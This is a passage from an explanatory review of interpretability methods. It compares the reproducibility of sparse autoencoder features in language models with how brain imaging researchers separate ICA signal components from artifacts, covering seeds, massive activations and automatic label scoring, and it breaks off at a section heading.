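Brzozowski and Chung also object that a shared mean can inflate the cosine between features. Activations often have a large mean in common, and features built from them inherit it unless it is subtracted first. Suppose that two features each have a component of length 3 along the mean and a component of length 4 along a direction of their own, with all three directions at right angles. Each feature has length 5, so their cosine is 9/25, or 0.36, although their distinctive parts are unrelated. The cluster centres for Pythia had an average cosine of 0.362, which dropped to 0.002 when Brzozowski and Chung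 subtracted the mean. Fel and colleagues write that they standardized the activations, which would have removed the mean, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code.

The new experiments cover only one class of images (rabbits) and one layer of one language model, with no search for better settings, so an archetypal constraint might still help stability elsewhere. But the original comparison was still unfair, because only the archetypal SAEs had a common starting point.

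The criticism doesn't undermine the other results of Fel and colleagues. On artificial collages of known objects, archetypal SAEs identified the objects with about 95% accuracy, compared with 80–83% for ordinary SAEs. Because this test checks the answers against known objects, a shared starting point can't explain the result in the same way. It is unclear whether the benefit extends to language models, since Gerasimov and colleagues could not get competitive reconstruction from archetypal SAEs on text.

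### Other ways to score well without converging

Any SAE would get a perfect stability score if every run used the same seed and the same data. Runs can share a seed by accident. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection had started from the same seed. An earlier study had used that collection to match features between neighbouring layers, and its positive results may partly reflect the shared seed.

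A more recent study may have the same problem. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with SAEs trained on 500 million. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of the features passed the matching rule at 5 million tokens and 29% at 50 million, even though the smaller runs reconstructed the activations nearly as well as the 500-million-token run. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that individual features would return.

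Even these percentages may be too high. Ghosh and colleagues give three examples of matched features, and in two of them the feature has the same position in both dictionaries, 1507 in one example and 2782 in the other. This would almost never happen with independent random starts, so the runs probably shared their initial weights.

Retrained SAEs can also learn similar features but activate different ones on the same token. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M with different seeds, and the matched features had an average similarity of 0.81. But on the same token, the number of features active in both SAEs, divided by the number active in either, averaged only 0.40. Each SAE had 40 active features, so about 23 of them were also active in the other SAE. The similarity of two dictionaries therefore does not test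 an auditor's claim that a certain feature was active while a model lied.

### Consistency as a standard measure

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, want researchers to report feature consistency routinely, alongside reconstruction error. They measure consistency with a score from the ICA literature, which pairs the features of two dictionaries one to one and averages the absolute cosine similarity over the pairs. The best TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M scored 0.80, and the team concludes that high consistency is achievable.

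Rare features, where auditors may need the most help, scored below that average. The 127 rarest, active at most 2.4 times per million tokens, had an average similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for the 33 most common. The team also chose the settings for each type of SAE that gave the highest consistency, so an SAE tuned for something else would probably score lower.

Taking absolute values is also questionable. It makes sense in ICA, where a component's sign is arbitrary. But most SAEs allow only non-negative activations, so a feature and its opposite represent different things, and this score would treat them as identical.

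Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs more consistent than ReLU ones, but Paulo and Belrose found the opposite, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. Brzozowski and Chung report that some of the disagreement has been suggested to come from different numbers of dead features, which never activate. The question seems unsettled, so an auditor can't assume that one type is more stable and has to measure the stability of the SAE in use.

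Features can be accurate even when their consistency is low. The team trained SAEs with 160 features on one of its artificial datasets, which had only 80 true features. The learned features matched the true ones with an average similarity of 0.95, but matched those of other SAEs at only 0.77. Because the SAEs had more features than they needed, each learned a different set of good approximations.

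Some researchers object that interpretability can be good enough without perfect consistency, and that requiring it would hold back exploration. Song and colleagues accept that features from a single run are useful for exploration, but they want stability to be measured for claims about causation or safety. This division is reasonable for audits, since auditors can still use an unstable feature to find questions to investigate.

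### Combining features from several runs

Gerasimov and colleagues also tried building a more stable dictionary from existing ones. They pooled the features of several SAEs, dropped near-duplicates and kept the 16,384 with the highest reappearance rates. They then used these features to initialize the dictionary of a new SAE, which they trained briefly, on about 2 million tokens. The new SAE explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one. It did slightly better on sparse probing and automatic interpretation, and slightly worse on two tests that remove features.

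Archetypal SAEs share a starting point, but this method selects features that independent runs had already found, so their reappearance rates are real evidence of stability. The brief training lowered some of those rates, which suggests that less stable directions can help with reconstruction.

When searching, an auditor would do better to keep the whole pool and record each feature's reappearance rate, because choosing only the most stable features could discard a rare one that matters. The pool would also include interpretable features that a single run missed, and the auditor could treat those with low rates as leads.

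### When retraining must give the same answer

An SAE is identifiable if independent runs, given unlimited data, are bound to reach nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same activity, apart from order and sign. Nelson and colleagues proved that this holds under certain conditions. The SAE must rebuild the activations accurately, and the data must contain enough different combinations of features. The dictionary must also satisfy

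(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

with a small δ, for every z that uses only features active in either of two observed samples. In effect, those features must be close to right angles.

Two training runs could divide activity differently between similar features and still rebuild the activations almost equally well. Moving 1 unit of activity from one feature to another changes the rebuilt activations by a squared distance of 2 if the features are at right angles, but by only 2 − 2 × 0.9 = 0.2 if their cosine is 0.9.

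The team designed SAEs to meet these conditions by allowing negative activity, penalizing features that are too similar and using a multi-step encoder. On artificial data, the overlap in active features between runs rose from 0.11 for a standard TopK SAE to 0.997. On Pythia-160M, the same design scored 0.38, slightly below the standard SAE's 0.40. Allowing negative activity without the other changes gave the highest overlap on that model, 0.63.

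The theory therefore works well on data that fit its assumptions, but it does not yet give auditors a guarantee for a language model. The guarantee weakens as reconstruction error grows, and the SAEs on Pythia still had substantial errors. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review of interpretability for safety, recommends that researchers describe an SAE's features as "one valid approximate decomposition" and report their stability across seeds.

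### Going back to neurons

Some researchers have gone back to studying the model's own neurons, which doesn't require learning a dictionary. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that individual neurons are mostly understandable, and estimated that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main function if positive and negative activations are counted separately. In November, Anthropic reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability* that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. Both findings challenge the usual reason for training SAEs instead of reading neurons directly.

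Neurons are part of the model, so an auditor doesn't have to choose a seed, a dictionary size or a sparsity level, and two auditors who examine the same model will always find the same neurons. But this agreement is guaranteed, as it was for the archetypal runs at the start of training, so it isn't evidence that neurons are the right parts to study. One way to get that evidence is to change a neuron's activity and check whether the model's behaviour changes as expected from the neuron's label.

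Neurons also cover only part of the model. Many SAEs work on the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. Brzozowski and Chung point out that the coordinates of the residual stream are arbitrary, so there is no special reason to read them one at a time. If a concept such as deception involves many neurons, an auditor also has to decide which ones belong together, and another auditor might group them differently.

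## How did brain imaging tell brain signals from artifacts?

A component can return in every run and still be an artifact, as the one from a digital watch did in the Icasso test. *Hand classification of fMRI ICA noise components* (Griffanti, Douaud and colleagues, 2017) cites studies in which 70–90% of the components from single fMRI scans came from head motion, blood vessels, breathing, the scanner or other sources of noise. Researchers therefore have to sort the components, and the accepted standard is still for a trained person to look at each one.

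### What a trained person looks for

Griffanti and colleagues recommend checking a component's map, its time course and its power spectrum, which shows how much of the time course comes from slow fluctuations and how much comes from fast ones.

| | Brain signal | Artifact |
|---|---|---|
| Map | a few large clusters that peak in grey matter, the tissue with most of the nerve cell bodies | many small clusters; peaks in white matter, fluid or blood vessels; a ring around the brain; stripes |
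| Time course | fairly regular oscillation | sudden jumps, or a change in the pattern of oscillation |
| Power spectrum | mostly slow, with a strong peak between 0.01 and 0.1 cycles per second | mostly fast, mostly extremely slow, or spread over all frequencies |

Many of these signs have a physical explanation. When the head moves, voxels at the edge of the brain switch between tissue and empty space, which produces the ring. The time course should then jump when the software that tracks head position registers a movement.

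The map is the most important of the three, but it can mislead. Branches of one large artery run through the insula, a fold of cortex, so a component caused by the pulse can look like activity there. The spectrum helps identify such a component because the pulse is fast. It doesn't help with the sagittal sinus, a large vein close to the visual cortex, because the vein's signal is as slow as the brain's. For that, the rater has to raise the map's threshold until only the strongest voxels remain, and check whether they are in the vein or in grey matter.

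The spectrum is also less useful when the scanner is slow. If a scanner takes one image every T seconds, a frequency f looks the same as |f − k/T| for any whole number k. Griffanti and colleagues use one older dataset with an image every 2.21 seconds, so a heartbeat of 1 cycle per second appears at |1 − 2/2.21|, or about 0.095 cycles per second, which is within the range of brain signals. In the UK Biobank scans, with an image every 0.735 seconds, the same heartbeat appears at 0.36 cycles per second, well outside that range.

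Griffanti and colleagues apply the rule "innocent until proven guilty" to doubtful cases, keeping a component unless it is clearly an artifact. They reason that, for many researchers, discarding brain signal does more harm than leaving in some noise, which later steps may be able to correct. If a component shows typical signs of noise but matches no known artifact, the rater still removes it. If it mixes signal and noise, such as a brain network combined with the sagittal sinus, the rater labels it "unknown" and keeps it.

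### How far raters agree

For *Impact of automated ICA-based denoising of fMRI data in acute stroke patients*, Carone, Licenik and colleagues (2017) scanned 20 people up to four times in the month after a stroke. Two raters practised on a few patients until they agreed on 95% of components, then labelled the study's scans independently and agreed on 94.7%. When they repeated the labelling a month later, one rater matched 95.4% of their own earlier labels and the other matched 97.2%.

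These figures are good, but somewhat less impressive than they look. An average scan had 54 components, of which only about 8 were signal according to the agreed labels. Two people labeling at random in those proportions would agree about 74% of the time (0.15² + 0.85² ≈ 0.74). The raters' agreement was about 80% of the way from that level to perfect agreement. They still disagreed on nearly three components per scan, which is a lot if most of the disputes were about possible signals.

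Carone and colleagues discussed the disagreements as a group, and a third author settled them. This common procedure produces consistent labels, but the people involved may share the same misconceptions. Griffanti and colleagues acknowledge that hand labelling has "no absolute ground truth". Agreement may also be lower in EEG. In *A Toolbox and Crowdsourcing Platform for Automatic Labeling of Independent Components*, Soghoyan, Ledovsky and colleagues (2021) found that experts often disagreed about what an EEG component was.

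### Programs that copy human labels

Labelling 50 components per scan by hand is impractical for thousands of people, so researchers wrote programs to do it. An early one, described in *Automatic independent component labeling for artifact removal in fMRI*, mislabelled 20–30% of components, and several later programs did better.

FIX learns from components that researchers label by hand in some of their own scans. It computes more than 180 measurements for each component. *ICA-based artifact removal diminishes scan site differences in multi-center resting-state fMRI* (Feis, Smith and colleagues, 2015) describes some of them: the sizes of the clusters, the share of the map on the brain's boundary, the overlap with the sagittal sinus, the size of the jumps in the time course, and the time course's correlation with head motion. A combination of standard classifiers learns to predict the human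 labels from these measurements. It then gives each new component a score, and FIX removes those that score below a threshold the user sets.

ICA-AROMA looks only for head motion and needs no new labels. Pavlovich, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *The efficacy of resting-state fMRI denoising pipelines for motion correction*, list its four measurements:

- the amount of fast fluctuation in the time course
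- the correlation between the time course and estimated head motion
- the share of the map at the edges of the brain
- the share of the map in the fluid around and inside the brain

ICLabel is a popular tool for classifying EEG components. Its developers collected more than 200,000 components from over 6,000 recordings and gathered labels for about 6,000 of the components through a public website, which also teaches visitors how to recognise them (*ICLabel*, 2019). *Independent Low-Rank Matrix Analysis-Based Automatic Artifact Reduction Technique* lists ICLabel's seven classes: brain, muscle, eye, heart, line noise (the hum of the power supply), channel noise (from a faulty electrode, for example) and other. ICLabel gives each component a probability for every class, such as 60% for brain and 30% for muscle.

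The published accuracy of FIX or ICLabel measures how closely it agrees with human raters. If a team of raters regularly mistook the artery in the insula for brain activity, FIX would learn the mistake from their labels, and a test on more labels from the same team would score the mistake as correct.

Sochat, Supekar and colleagues (2014), in *A Robust Classifier to Distinguish Noise from fMRI Independent Components*, trained a classifier on 246 measurements. A single reader labelled all the components from individual scans, and the classifier found 91% of those the reader called noise. Separate classifiers for eye movements, head motion and the brain's fluid-filled ventricles each missed more than half of their targets, and classifiers for three brain areas did no better than chance. The measurements were therefore good enough to reproduce one person's general idea of noise, but not to identify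 most of the sources. The eye classifier was still 98% accurate, but only 30 of the 880 components came from the eyes, so never labelling a component as an eye movement would have been 97% accurate.

### Testing a physical cause

The multi-echo method, which Kundu and colleagues developed, doesn't learn from human labels. After each radio pulse from the scanner, the signal from the brain fades, and the scanner can measure it at several moments, called echo times (TE). The strength of the signal is roughly

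S = S₀ · exp(−R · TE)

where S₀ is the initial strength and R is the rate of fading. Changes in blood oxygen alter R, while head motion and many scanner faults mainly alter S₀. For small changes,

ΔS / S ≈ ΔS₀ / S₀ − TE · ΔR

Suppose the scanner measures the signal at echo times of 15, 30 and 45 milliseconds. If extra oxygen lowers R by 0.5 per second, the signal rises by 0.75%, 1.5% and 2.25%. If a movement raises S₀ by 1.5%, the signal rises by 1.5% at all three times. The method keeps components whose signal changes grow with echo time and discards the others.

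This tests what caused the component, so its result can be correct even when human raters disagree. The closest equivalent in an audit is inhibiting a feature, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The multi-echo test detects changes in blood oxygen, but changes in breathing or heart rate can produce these without any neural activity, so the test can't rule out every artifact. It also needs at least three echo times, which slows the scan or lowers its resolution, and researchers can't apply it to ordinary scans, which have only one.

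Another way to test what causes a component is to compare it with a different kind of scan. In *A novel approach for assessing hypoperfusion in stroke*, Hu, Kirilina and colleagues (2021) studied 37 stroke patients, looking for components that showed where blood flow was too low. Most fMRI researchers would treat such components as artifacts because they don't reflect neural activity. The team chose likely components by eye, looking for ones on one side of the brain and in the territory of the affected artery. The maps resembled the areas of delayed blood flow on a standard scan with an injected contrast agent, and the components disappeared after blood flow had been successfully restored. Choosing components near the damage partly guaranteed the resemblance, but the disappearance is harder to explain that way.

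The study also shows that whether a signal counts as an artifact depends on the question being asked. A map of poor blood flow, which is noise to someone studying brain networks, is something a doctor treating a stroke can use for diagnosis.

### Which mistake is worse?

A higher FIX threshold removes more artifacts but also more brain signal. FIX's developers measure accuracy as

(3 × true positive rate + true negative rate) / 4

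The true positive rate is the share of signal components that FIX keeps, and the true negative rate is the share of artifacts that it removes. The true positive rate is weighted by 3 on the judgement that losing signal is worse than keeping noise. The table applies this formula and two other weightings to the results of Carone and colleagues, who trained FIX on stroke patients. All figures except the thresholds are percentages.

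| Threshold | Signal kept | Artifacts removed | FIX's formula | Equal weights | Weights reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 97.3 | 71.8 | 90.9 | 84.6 | 78.2 |
| 10 | 96.3 | 78.5 | 91.9 | 87.4 | 83.0 |
| 20 | 91.7 | 86.9 | 90.5 | 89.3 | 88.1 |
| 30 | 88.0 | 91.6 | 88.9 | 89.8 | 90.7 |
| 40 | 83.6 | 94.0 | 86.2 | 88.8 | 91.4 |
| 50 | 79.4 | 96.0 | 83.6 | 87.7 | 91.9 |

For the same classifier and scans, the best threshold is 10 with FIX's formula, 30 with equal weights and 50 with the weights reversed. Carone and colleagues instead chose 20, the threshold that removed the most artifacts while keeping more than 90% of the signal. Hu and colleagues chose the highest threshold at which FIX lost none of their blood-flow components.

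For each component, the formula favours signal by more than three to one, because artifacts are much more common. In a scan with 8 signal components and 46 artifacts, losing one signal component lowers the score by about 9 points, and keeping one artifact lowers it by about half a point. Losing one signal component therefore counts as much as keeping about 17 artifacts. A program that removed nothing would score 75%.

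These weights make sense for cleaning a scan, where the researcher then analyses whatever is left. They would be a poor choice for someone who wants to announce a new brain network, because accepting an artifact is the worse mistake there. A component shouldn't pass in that case just because nobody could identify it.

### Labels on unfamiliar data

FIX comes with a ready-made training file based on healthy volunteers. Carone and colleagues used this file to run FIX on their stroke patients, who had been scanned in the same type of scanner and with the same settings as the volunteers. At a threshold of 10, FIX kept all the signal but removed only 4% of the artifacts. At 20, it removed 66% of the artifacts but lost nearly a quarter of the signal. By FIX's formula, its best score at any threshold was about 76%, one point better than removing nothing.

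Carone and colleagues concluded that stroke changes both the signal and the noise. Other differences may have contributed, since the patients were 56 to 94 years old and different people had probably labelled the volunteers' scans. Whatever the cause, training FIX on the patients' scans solved the problem. ICA-AROMA needed no retraining and also made the networks more reproducible between random halves of the group. Unlike the retrained FIX, it did not make individual networks stand out more clearly.

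A new scanner can also cause trouble. Sochat and colleagues trained their classifier on healthy people and tested it on three other groups.

| Test data | Artifacts found | Other components correctly kept |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy people, same data as in training (cross-validated) | 91% | 82% |
| People with schizophrenia, same scanner | 89% | 83% |
| Healthy people, another institution, equivalent scanner | 88% | 88% |
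| Healthy people, another institution, different scanner | 72% | 92% |

The same rater labelled all four datasets, so disagreement between raters can't explain the drop in the last row. The classifier kept more of the good components in that dataset than in any other, and its additional errors were all missed artifacts. A user who checked only whether the familiar brain networks had been kept would not have noticed these errors.

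Baxter, Fitzgibbon and colleagues (2019), in *Optimising neonatal fMRI data analysis*, trained FIX on scans of 15 newborns. Tested on each baby after training on the other 14, it typically kept 100% of the signal and removed 95% of the artifacts. These figures are probably a little too high, because the final test used hand labels that had been revised after comparison with FIX's output. Whenever the two differed, the researchers rechecked the component, corrected the label if they thought it was wrong, and retrained FIX. They stopped when all the remaining differences were clearly FIX's mistakes. This catches careless errors well, but it can only bring the labels closer to FIX's output.

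Age is a problem for ICLabel as well, because its training data came mostly from adults. *Minimum data requirements and automated preprocessing for reliable EEG biomarkers*, a study of Rett syndrome, a childhood disorder, warns that ICLabel may put children's brain components in the "other" class. The researchers used ICLabel only to find eye and muscle artifacts, which look much the same at any age.

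In rats, one of the human rules failed altogether. Liu, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *An open database of resting-state fMRI in awake rats*, explain that human brain signals tend to form large clusters because most of the human brain is cortex. Two thirds of a rat's brain lies below the cortex and contains many small, distinct structures, so a real signal may appear as a small cluster. The team dropped the rule about cluster size. They treated a component as noise if it had at least one sign that they considered decisive, or two of these three:

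- a map mainly in white matter, in the ventricles or at the edge of the brain
- sudden jumps in the time course
- a spectrum that was flat, or dominated by very slow or fast fluctuations

With these rules, they labelled about half of the components as noise, a much smaller share than in most human studies. They had no independent check of this. But because they knew why the rule worked in people, they could see that it was unsuitable. It would be much harder to see which of FIX's 180 measurements no longer applied.

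### Full and partial regression

After finding the artifacts, researchers subtract them from the scan in one of two ways. The two methods give different results when an artifact's time course correlates with a signal's.

Full regression, which the software calls "aggressive", fits each voxel's time course using only the artifacts and subtracts the whole fit. Partial regression fits each voxel using all the components, including the signals, and subtracts only the part of the fit that belongs to the artifacts. If Y holds the voxels' time courses, M those of all the components, and N those of the artifacts alone, then

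full: Y − N · (N⁺Y)

partial: Y − N · (the rows of M⁺Y that belong to artifacts)

where ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse, which gives the best fit by least squares.

Suppose a voxel's time course is 2c + n, where c is a component labelled as signal and n is one labelled as motion. Both have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.6. Full regression fits the time course with n alone. The coefficient is 2 × 0.6 + 1 = 2.2, so subtracting the fitted n leaves 2c − 1.2n. Partial regression fits c and n together, which gives coefficients of 2 and 1, and subtracts only n, which leaves 2c.

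Which answer is better depends on why c and n correlate. If c is pure brain activity, and the person happened to move whenever it was strong, then partial regression is right and full regression has removed 36% of the signal's variance. But c might be contaminated by motion, for example if c = 0.8b + 0.6n, where b is the real brain activity. Partial regression then leaves 1.6b + 1.2n, in which 36% of the variance is still motion, while full regression leaves only the brain activity, 1.6b. The recorded data could be identical in both cases, so researchers can't tell from the fit which method to use.

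*Resting-State Functional Connectivity in the Infant Brain*, a review of methods, points out that in practice, components usually contain both signal and noise, so removing any of them risks losing brain activity. Carone and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Pavlovich and colleagues (for ICA-AROMA) all used partial regression, which fits the rule of keeping whatever might be signal. Carone and colleagues also tried full regression and found that the networks stood out about as clearly.

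Both methods use up data, because removing a component also removes one degree of freedom, roughly the equivalent of one image. In the stroke scans, which had 120 images each, the retrained FIX used up the equivalent of 35% of the images and ICA-AROMA 25%.

### Does removing artifacts help?

In the newborn study, Baxter and colleagues pressed a blunt pin against each baby's foot ten times. This often makes babies pull the leg away, so movement and brain response can coincide. FIX increased the number of voxels showing a significant group response from 1,311 to 66,756, and the activity covered many more of the regions known to respond to pain. With another standard statistical method, the increase was smaller, from 30,837 to 82,837.

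A better test of cleaning is whether it removes a false difference and preserves a real one, because more activity isn't necessarily more accurate. Feis and colleagues compared 36 healthy people scanned in the Netherlands with 36 scanned in England on a different make of scanner. Before cleaning, all 15 brain networks differed significantly between the two groups. After FIX, 7 did, and the number of voxels with a significant difference fell by 98%. Of the voxels that still differed, 85% were in one visual network. A difference in that network was to be expected, because the Dutch participants had their eyes closed and the English participants had theirs open. If FIX had simply removed most of the information in the scans, this difference should have disappeared too.

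Pavlovich and colleagues had less encouraging results in a much larger comparison. They tested 14 combinations of cleaning methods on three public datasets, which together included almost 2,900 people before exclusions for excessive movement. For each person, they measured how strongly activity correlated between each pair of 300 brain regions. They checked whether people who moved more had systematically different correlations, and how well the correlations predicted about 80 measures of thinking, emotion and personality.

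Their baseline subtracted estimated head motion and the average signals from white matter and fluid, without ICA. Adding FIX or ICA-AROMA weakened the link with motion only slightly. The largest improvements came from also removing fluctuations shared by much of the brain, either by subtracting the brain's average signal (global signal regression) or with a newer method called DiCER. A likely reason, given by Griffanti and colleagues, is that spatial ICA can't isolate a fluctuation that affects the whole brain, such as one caused by a change in breathing. Even a perfect classifier would miss it, because no component represents it.

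The effect on predicting behaviour was small and inconsistent. In the Human Connectome Project data, FIX with global signal regression gave the best predictions. Its predicted cognitive scores correlated with the real scores at 0.17 on average, or about 3% of the variance. Five rounds of DiCER after FIX gave the worst predictions in that dataset but the best in another, the Brain Genomics Superstruct Project, where the correlation for cognitive scores was 0.099, compared with 0.069 for the baseline. Adding FIX alone made predictions slightly better in the first dataset and slightly worse in the second.

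These results are compatible with the newborn study. Pavlovich and colleagues excluded the people who moved most, who probably had the most to gain from cleaning, and a questionnaire score may be hard to predict from any scan. But the results show that a method can score well on removing motion without making the data more useful. The most aggressive cleaning will nearly always do well on a test for leftover noise, since it removes almost everything.

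Pavlovich and colleagues also ran ICA-AROMA ten times on the same scans to see how much the results varied. With five rounds of DiCER, the average correlation for cognitive scores ranged from 0.058 to 0.095 across runs, a wider range than the gap between the baseline and the best method in that dataset. They advise running ICA-AROMA several times and reporting the full range of results. They expect FIX to vary too, but did not test this because repeating it takes too much computing power.

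## What counts as an artifact inside a language model, and do feature labels catch it?

An artifact in a brain scan comes from something other than brain activity, such as a moving head or a large vein. That definition doesn't carry over to language models, because a model computes every number in its own activations. An auditor wants to know what the model has learned to represent and how it uses those representations, so it is more useful to define an artifact as a feature, or a description of a feature, that arises from something else.

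| Source of the artifact | Example | A check that can expose it |
|---|---|---|
| The fitting method | Each SAE rebuilds one strong signal from its own set of features | Training the SAE again with another seed |
| The text | A feature responds to one common word, and would do so in an untrained model too | Training an SAE on a model with random weights |
| The label | The label mentions positive affirmations, but the feature also depends on a person's gender | Testing the label on new sentences |

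A feature can pass one of these checks and fail another. For example, a feature may have an accurate label even though an untrained model would have the same feature.

### One direction with nearly all the variance

The best-documented artifact of the fitting method affects the features that an auditor would probably examine first. In November 2026, Delisle and Tan trained TopK SAEs with different seeds on a middle layer of each of ten open models. They ranked the features by importance, meaning how much the model's predictions worsened when they set a feature to zero. In GPT-2, the most important features were less likely than random ones to reappear when the seed changed. Of the top 50, 47 did not reappear, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random.

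The cause is a small number of massive activations, which are enormous values at a few places in the activation list for a few tokens, often including the first token of a text. Early layers produce these values, which turn the tokens into attention sinks that draw much of the model's attention whatever the text is about.

Massive activations are rare, but they can account for most of the variance because variance depends on the square of a value. Suppose that 1 token in 100 has a value of 1,000 along one direction and the others have 0. The variance along that direction is 0.01 × 0.99 × 1,000², or 9,900. If all the other directions together have a variance of 100, this one direction accounts for 99% of the total. In the models that Delisle and Tan studied, the leading direction accounted for between 70% and 99.9%.

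This can make the usual measure of reconstruction almost meaningless. If w is the direction's share of the variance, the unexplained share of the total is

U = w · U₁ + (1 − w) · U₂

where U₁ is the unexplained share along the direction and U₂ is the unexplained share of everything else. SAEs rebuild the direction almost perfectly, so U₁ is close to 0. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B, w was 0.9989 and U₂ was 0.33, which makes U about 0.0004. The SAEs explained 99.96% of the variance but missed a third of the variance in all the other directions, where most of what an auditor is looking for presumably lies.

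### Why each SAE uses different features

Let v be the direction with the massive activations and u any direction at right angles to it. One SAE might learn these two features:

d₁ = 0.5v + 0.87u

d₂ = 0.5v − 0.87u

To rebuild a value of 1,000 along v, the SAE activates both features at 1,000, and their u components cancel. Another SAE can do the same with a different direction in place of u. The cosine between d₁ and its counterpart is then 0.25, far below the usual cutoff of 0.7. Both SAEs rebuild v perfectly, so TopK training doesn't push towards either one. Delisle and Tan call such features tiles. In each model, tiles made up about 1% of the features in use, and at most 2.6% of those tiles reappeared in another run.

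The example also shows why tiles seem important. Setting d₁ to zero leaves 500v − 870u, so the model receives half of the signal along v and a large value along u, where there should be none. Delisle and Tan separated these two effects in four models. Removing only the part of a feature that lay outside v did 88–100% as much damage as removing the whole feature, so the importance score had mostly measured a disturbance created by the removal itself.

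A single feature along v would need a total activity of 1,000 instead of 2,000, so a penalty on total activity should discourage tiles. Adding this penalty to the TopK SAEs on GPT-2 raised the share of the top 50 features that reappeared across runs from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction. For ReLU SAEs, which have the penalty by design, the share was 95–100% on every model tested. The explanation is incomplete, however. Although the penalty made the top GPT-2 features much more consistent across runs, it did not merge them into a single feature, and most still pointed only partly along v.

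### Removing a signal that the model needs

The repair resembles removing a nuisance signal from a scan. Delisle and Tan find the direction with PCA, subtract it from the activations, train the SAE on what is left, and add the direction back to the SAE's output. They also tried a version that requires less compute, which keeps the old SAE and excludes from the ranking any feature that points even slightly along the direction. This excluded less than 4% of the features in use.

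The table gives the share of features that returned in another run.

| Model | Variance on one direction | All features | Top 50 | Top 50, direction removed | Top 50, cheaper version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 47.8% | 6.0% | 99.5% | 95.0% |
| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 46.6% | 5.5% | 73.0% | 77.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9% | 66.2% | 39.5% | 94.5% | 90.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.4% | 62.9% | 6.0% | 92.0% | 90.0% |
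| Gemma-2-9B | 70.0% | 58.1% | 92.0% | 94.5% | 92.0% |

In the affected models, removing the direction raised the share for the top 50 features to between 73% and 99.5%. The share for the whole dictionary changed little, staying between 44% and 68%. Massive activations therefore explain why the top of the ranking is unreliable, but not why so many other features depend on the seed.

The comparison with a scan fails in one important way. Subtracting a heartbeat changes only the recording, but an SAE's output can go back into the model, which relies on the signal. When Delisle and Tan replaced the value along the direction with its overall average, the typical probability given to the correct next token fell by a factor of about 2.2 in GPT-2 and about 350 in Qwen. Doing the same to a random direction changed the probability by about 1% in both models.

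The direction comes from training. In Pythia-160M, it accounted for more than 90% of the variance in several middle layers, while the leading direction in untrained copies accounted for about 4–5%. So the direction is real, and only the way an SAE divides it among features is an artifact.

Ignoring the direction probably loses little information about a text's meaning. GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B predicted almost as well when each token's value along the direction was replaced with the average for its position, which suggests that the signal is nearly the same for every text. Qwen still did much worse, perhaps because its massive activations are not confined to the first token. Classifiers for sentiment, news topics and emotions worked equally well without the direction. Nobody has run the same check for deception, so an auditor should examine the direction separately before ignoring it.

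The size of the problem also depends on the length of the text excerpts. Every excerpt has a first token, so the same amount of text has more first tokens when it is split into shorter excerpts. In one test on Pythia-160M, the direction's share of the variance fell from 88% with excerpts of 128 tokens to 33% with excerpts of about 2,000. Delisle and Tan trained on excerpts of at most 128 tokens, so the effect may be weaker in an audit of long conversations.

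Many public SAEs avoid most of the problem because of how their developers prepared the data. OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 rescale every activation vector to the same length, much as Liu and Han do before running ICA. The developers of Qwen Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Qwen models, dropped extreme activations from the training data. This works on ordinary tokens, but when Delisle and Tan included tokens with extreme activations, two of the six SAEs they tested did worse than predicting the average. An auditor who uses an SAE trained this way has to leave out the same tokens.

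### How a language model writes and scores a label

Artifacts of the fitting method might not matter much if their labels gave them away. Automatic interpretation produces a label and a score for it, usually in five steps:

1. Run the model on a large collection of text and record where the feature is active.
2. Show another language model some excerpts in which the feature is active, and ask for a short description.
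3. Collect new excerpts, some with the feature active and some without.
4. Give a language model the description and one new excerpt at a time, and ask whether the feature is active there.
5. Compare the answers with the recorded activity.

Delisle and Tan used up to 50 active and 50 inactive excerpts per feature, and measured how strongly the scoring model favoured "yes" over "no" for each excerpt. The detection score is the share of active–inactive pairs in which the active excerpt got the higher value. For example, if three active excerpts get 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three inactive ones get 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the active excerpt has the higher value in eight of the nine pairs, so the score is 0.89. Guessing would score 0.5 on average.

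Fuzzing and simulation are two other ways to score a label. In fuzzing, the scoring model is given an excerpt with some tokens marked and predicts whether they are the ones that activate the feature. In simulation, it predicts how strongly the feature activates at every token, which takes more compute.

Detection scores revealed the problem in most of the affected models. When Qwen wrote the labels and Mistral, another open model, scored them, the 100 most important features in five models averaged between 0.47 and 0.57, compared with 0.72 to 0.81 for random features. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, whose most important features scored 0.84, slightly higher than its random ones. Its tiles are active almost exclusively at the start of a text, a pattern that is easy to describe and detect. A label can therefore be accurate even if the feature won't reappear in the next training run.

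The scores also depend on which models write and score the labels. The average score for GPT-2's most important features was 0.47 when Qwen wrote the labels and Mistral scored them, and 0.67 when the roles were reversed.

The scores also depend on the choice of inactive excerpts. Delisle and Tan repeated the test with inactive excerpts in which a feature with a similar direction was active. The average score for random features fell from 0.72–0.83 to 0.64–0.71. Many of the labels had evidently identified the general subject but not what distinguished the feature from similar ones. An auditor relying on such labels could confuse a feature for lying with one for stories about liars.

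A balanced test also doesn't account for how rare features are. Suppose the scoring model, using a label, correctly classifies 90% of active tokens and 90% of inactive ones, and the feature is active on 0.4% of tokens. In 100,000 tokens of ordinary text, the model would correctly mark 360 of the 400 active tokens as active, but it would also mark 9,960 inactive tokens as active. Only about 3% of the tokens it marked would actually be active.

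### Good labels for a model that has learned nothing

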